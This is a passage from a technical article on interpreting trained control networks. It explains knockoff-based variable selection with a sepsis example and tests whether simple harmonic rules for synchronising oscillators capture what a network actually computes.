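At each step, the method gives every variable a fake copy called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same statistical relationship to the other variables but no additional information about the outcome. A prediction model then gives an importance score to the real variable, $Z_j$, and to its knockoff, $\tilde{Z}_j$. The method keeps variable $j$ if

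$$W_j = Z_j - \tilde{Z}_j$$

is at least as large as a threshold $\tau$. For a useless variable, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive values are false. If 20 variables have $W_j \ge 0.5$ and two have $W_j \le -0.5$, about 10% of the 20 are probably false. The method uses the smallest threshold that keeps this estimate below a chosen limit.

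Ma and colleagues illustrate repeated selection with 20 variables. Variable 1 affects the reward, and variable 2 affects the next value of variable 1. Variables 3 to 11 depend only on their own past, and variables 12 to 20 are noise. Selecting for immediate reward kept only variable 1, and selecting to predict the whole next state kept variables 1 to 11. Repeated selection kept variables 1 and 2.

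In records of hospital patients with sepsis, it reduced 47 variables to three, including two measures of urine output. A policy trained on these three had an estimated reward of 0.31, compared with $-2.34$ for one trained on all 47. These estimates come from past records, because nobody treated patients with either policy.

For someone plotting an existing network, the method's main limitation is that it finds the variables the task needs, which may not be the ones the network uses. Using the network's action as the outcome, instead of the reward, would bring the selection closer to the variables the network uses. The method could still discard both of two variables that always match, because each adds nothing once the other is known.

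The method also selects from the variables it receives and doesn't combine them. Every oscillator's phase affects $r$, so choosing a few phases wouldn't work. A researcher would first have to add combinations such as $r$, $w$ and $v$ to the candidates.

### What a successful rule proves about the network

A rule that keeps 99% of the gain shows that its variables and form are almost enough for the task, at least from the starting states tested. It doesn't show that the network computes the same rule, because different policies can perform almost equally well, as in the walleye fishery.

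With 10 oscillators, another of O'Keeffe's networks, limited to the first harmonic but free to change its coefficients with the state, achieved 77% of the gain of a three-harmonic network. The two-constant law kept about as much using fixed higher harmonics. With 100 oscillators, the first-harmonic network's share fell to 25%, while the law kept 99%. Testing only with 10 oscillators could therefore have made two very different explanations look about equally good.

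A rule can even outperform the network without describing what the network does. In a separate test with 100 oscillators, rules with constant coefficients reduced the time by 11.4% with three harmonics and 13.3% with four. The network can't produce a fourth harmonic, so it can't be using the four-harmonic rule.

The evidence about the coefficients is more direct, because the network outputs them. Its average $a_2$ is near 0.5, but the best constant is 0.65 to 0.75, so the two-constant law isn't simply the network's average behaviour. Comparing the affine rule's coefficients with the network's in each state would show how closely the rule copies the network. To test whether the network uses $v$ to choose the sign of $b_1$, one could reverse $v$ in its input, leave the other inputs unchanged, and see whether $b_1$ changes sign.

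Testing under new conditions could also reveal differences between the law and the network, since a simplified model may fail where the original doesn't. O'Keeffe gave the oscillators different natural frequencies. The law still did better than the greedy rule when the frequencies had a standard deviation of 0.2, but at 0.4 the greedy rule reached the target more often. Running the network from the same starting states would show whether it fails in the same runs as the law.
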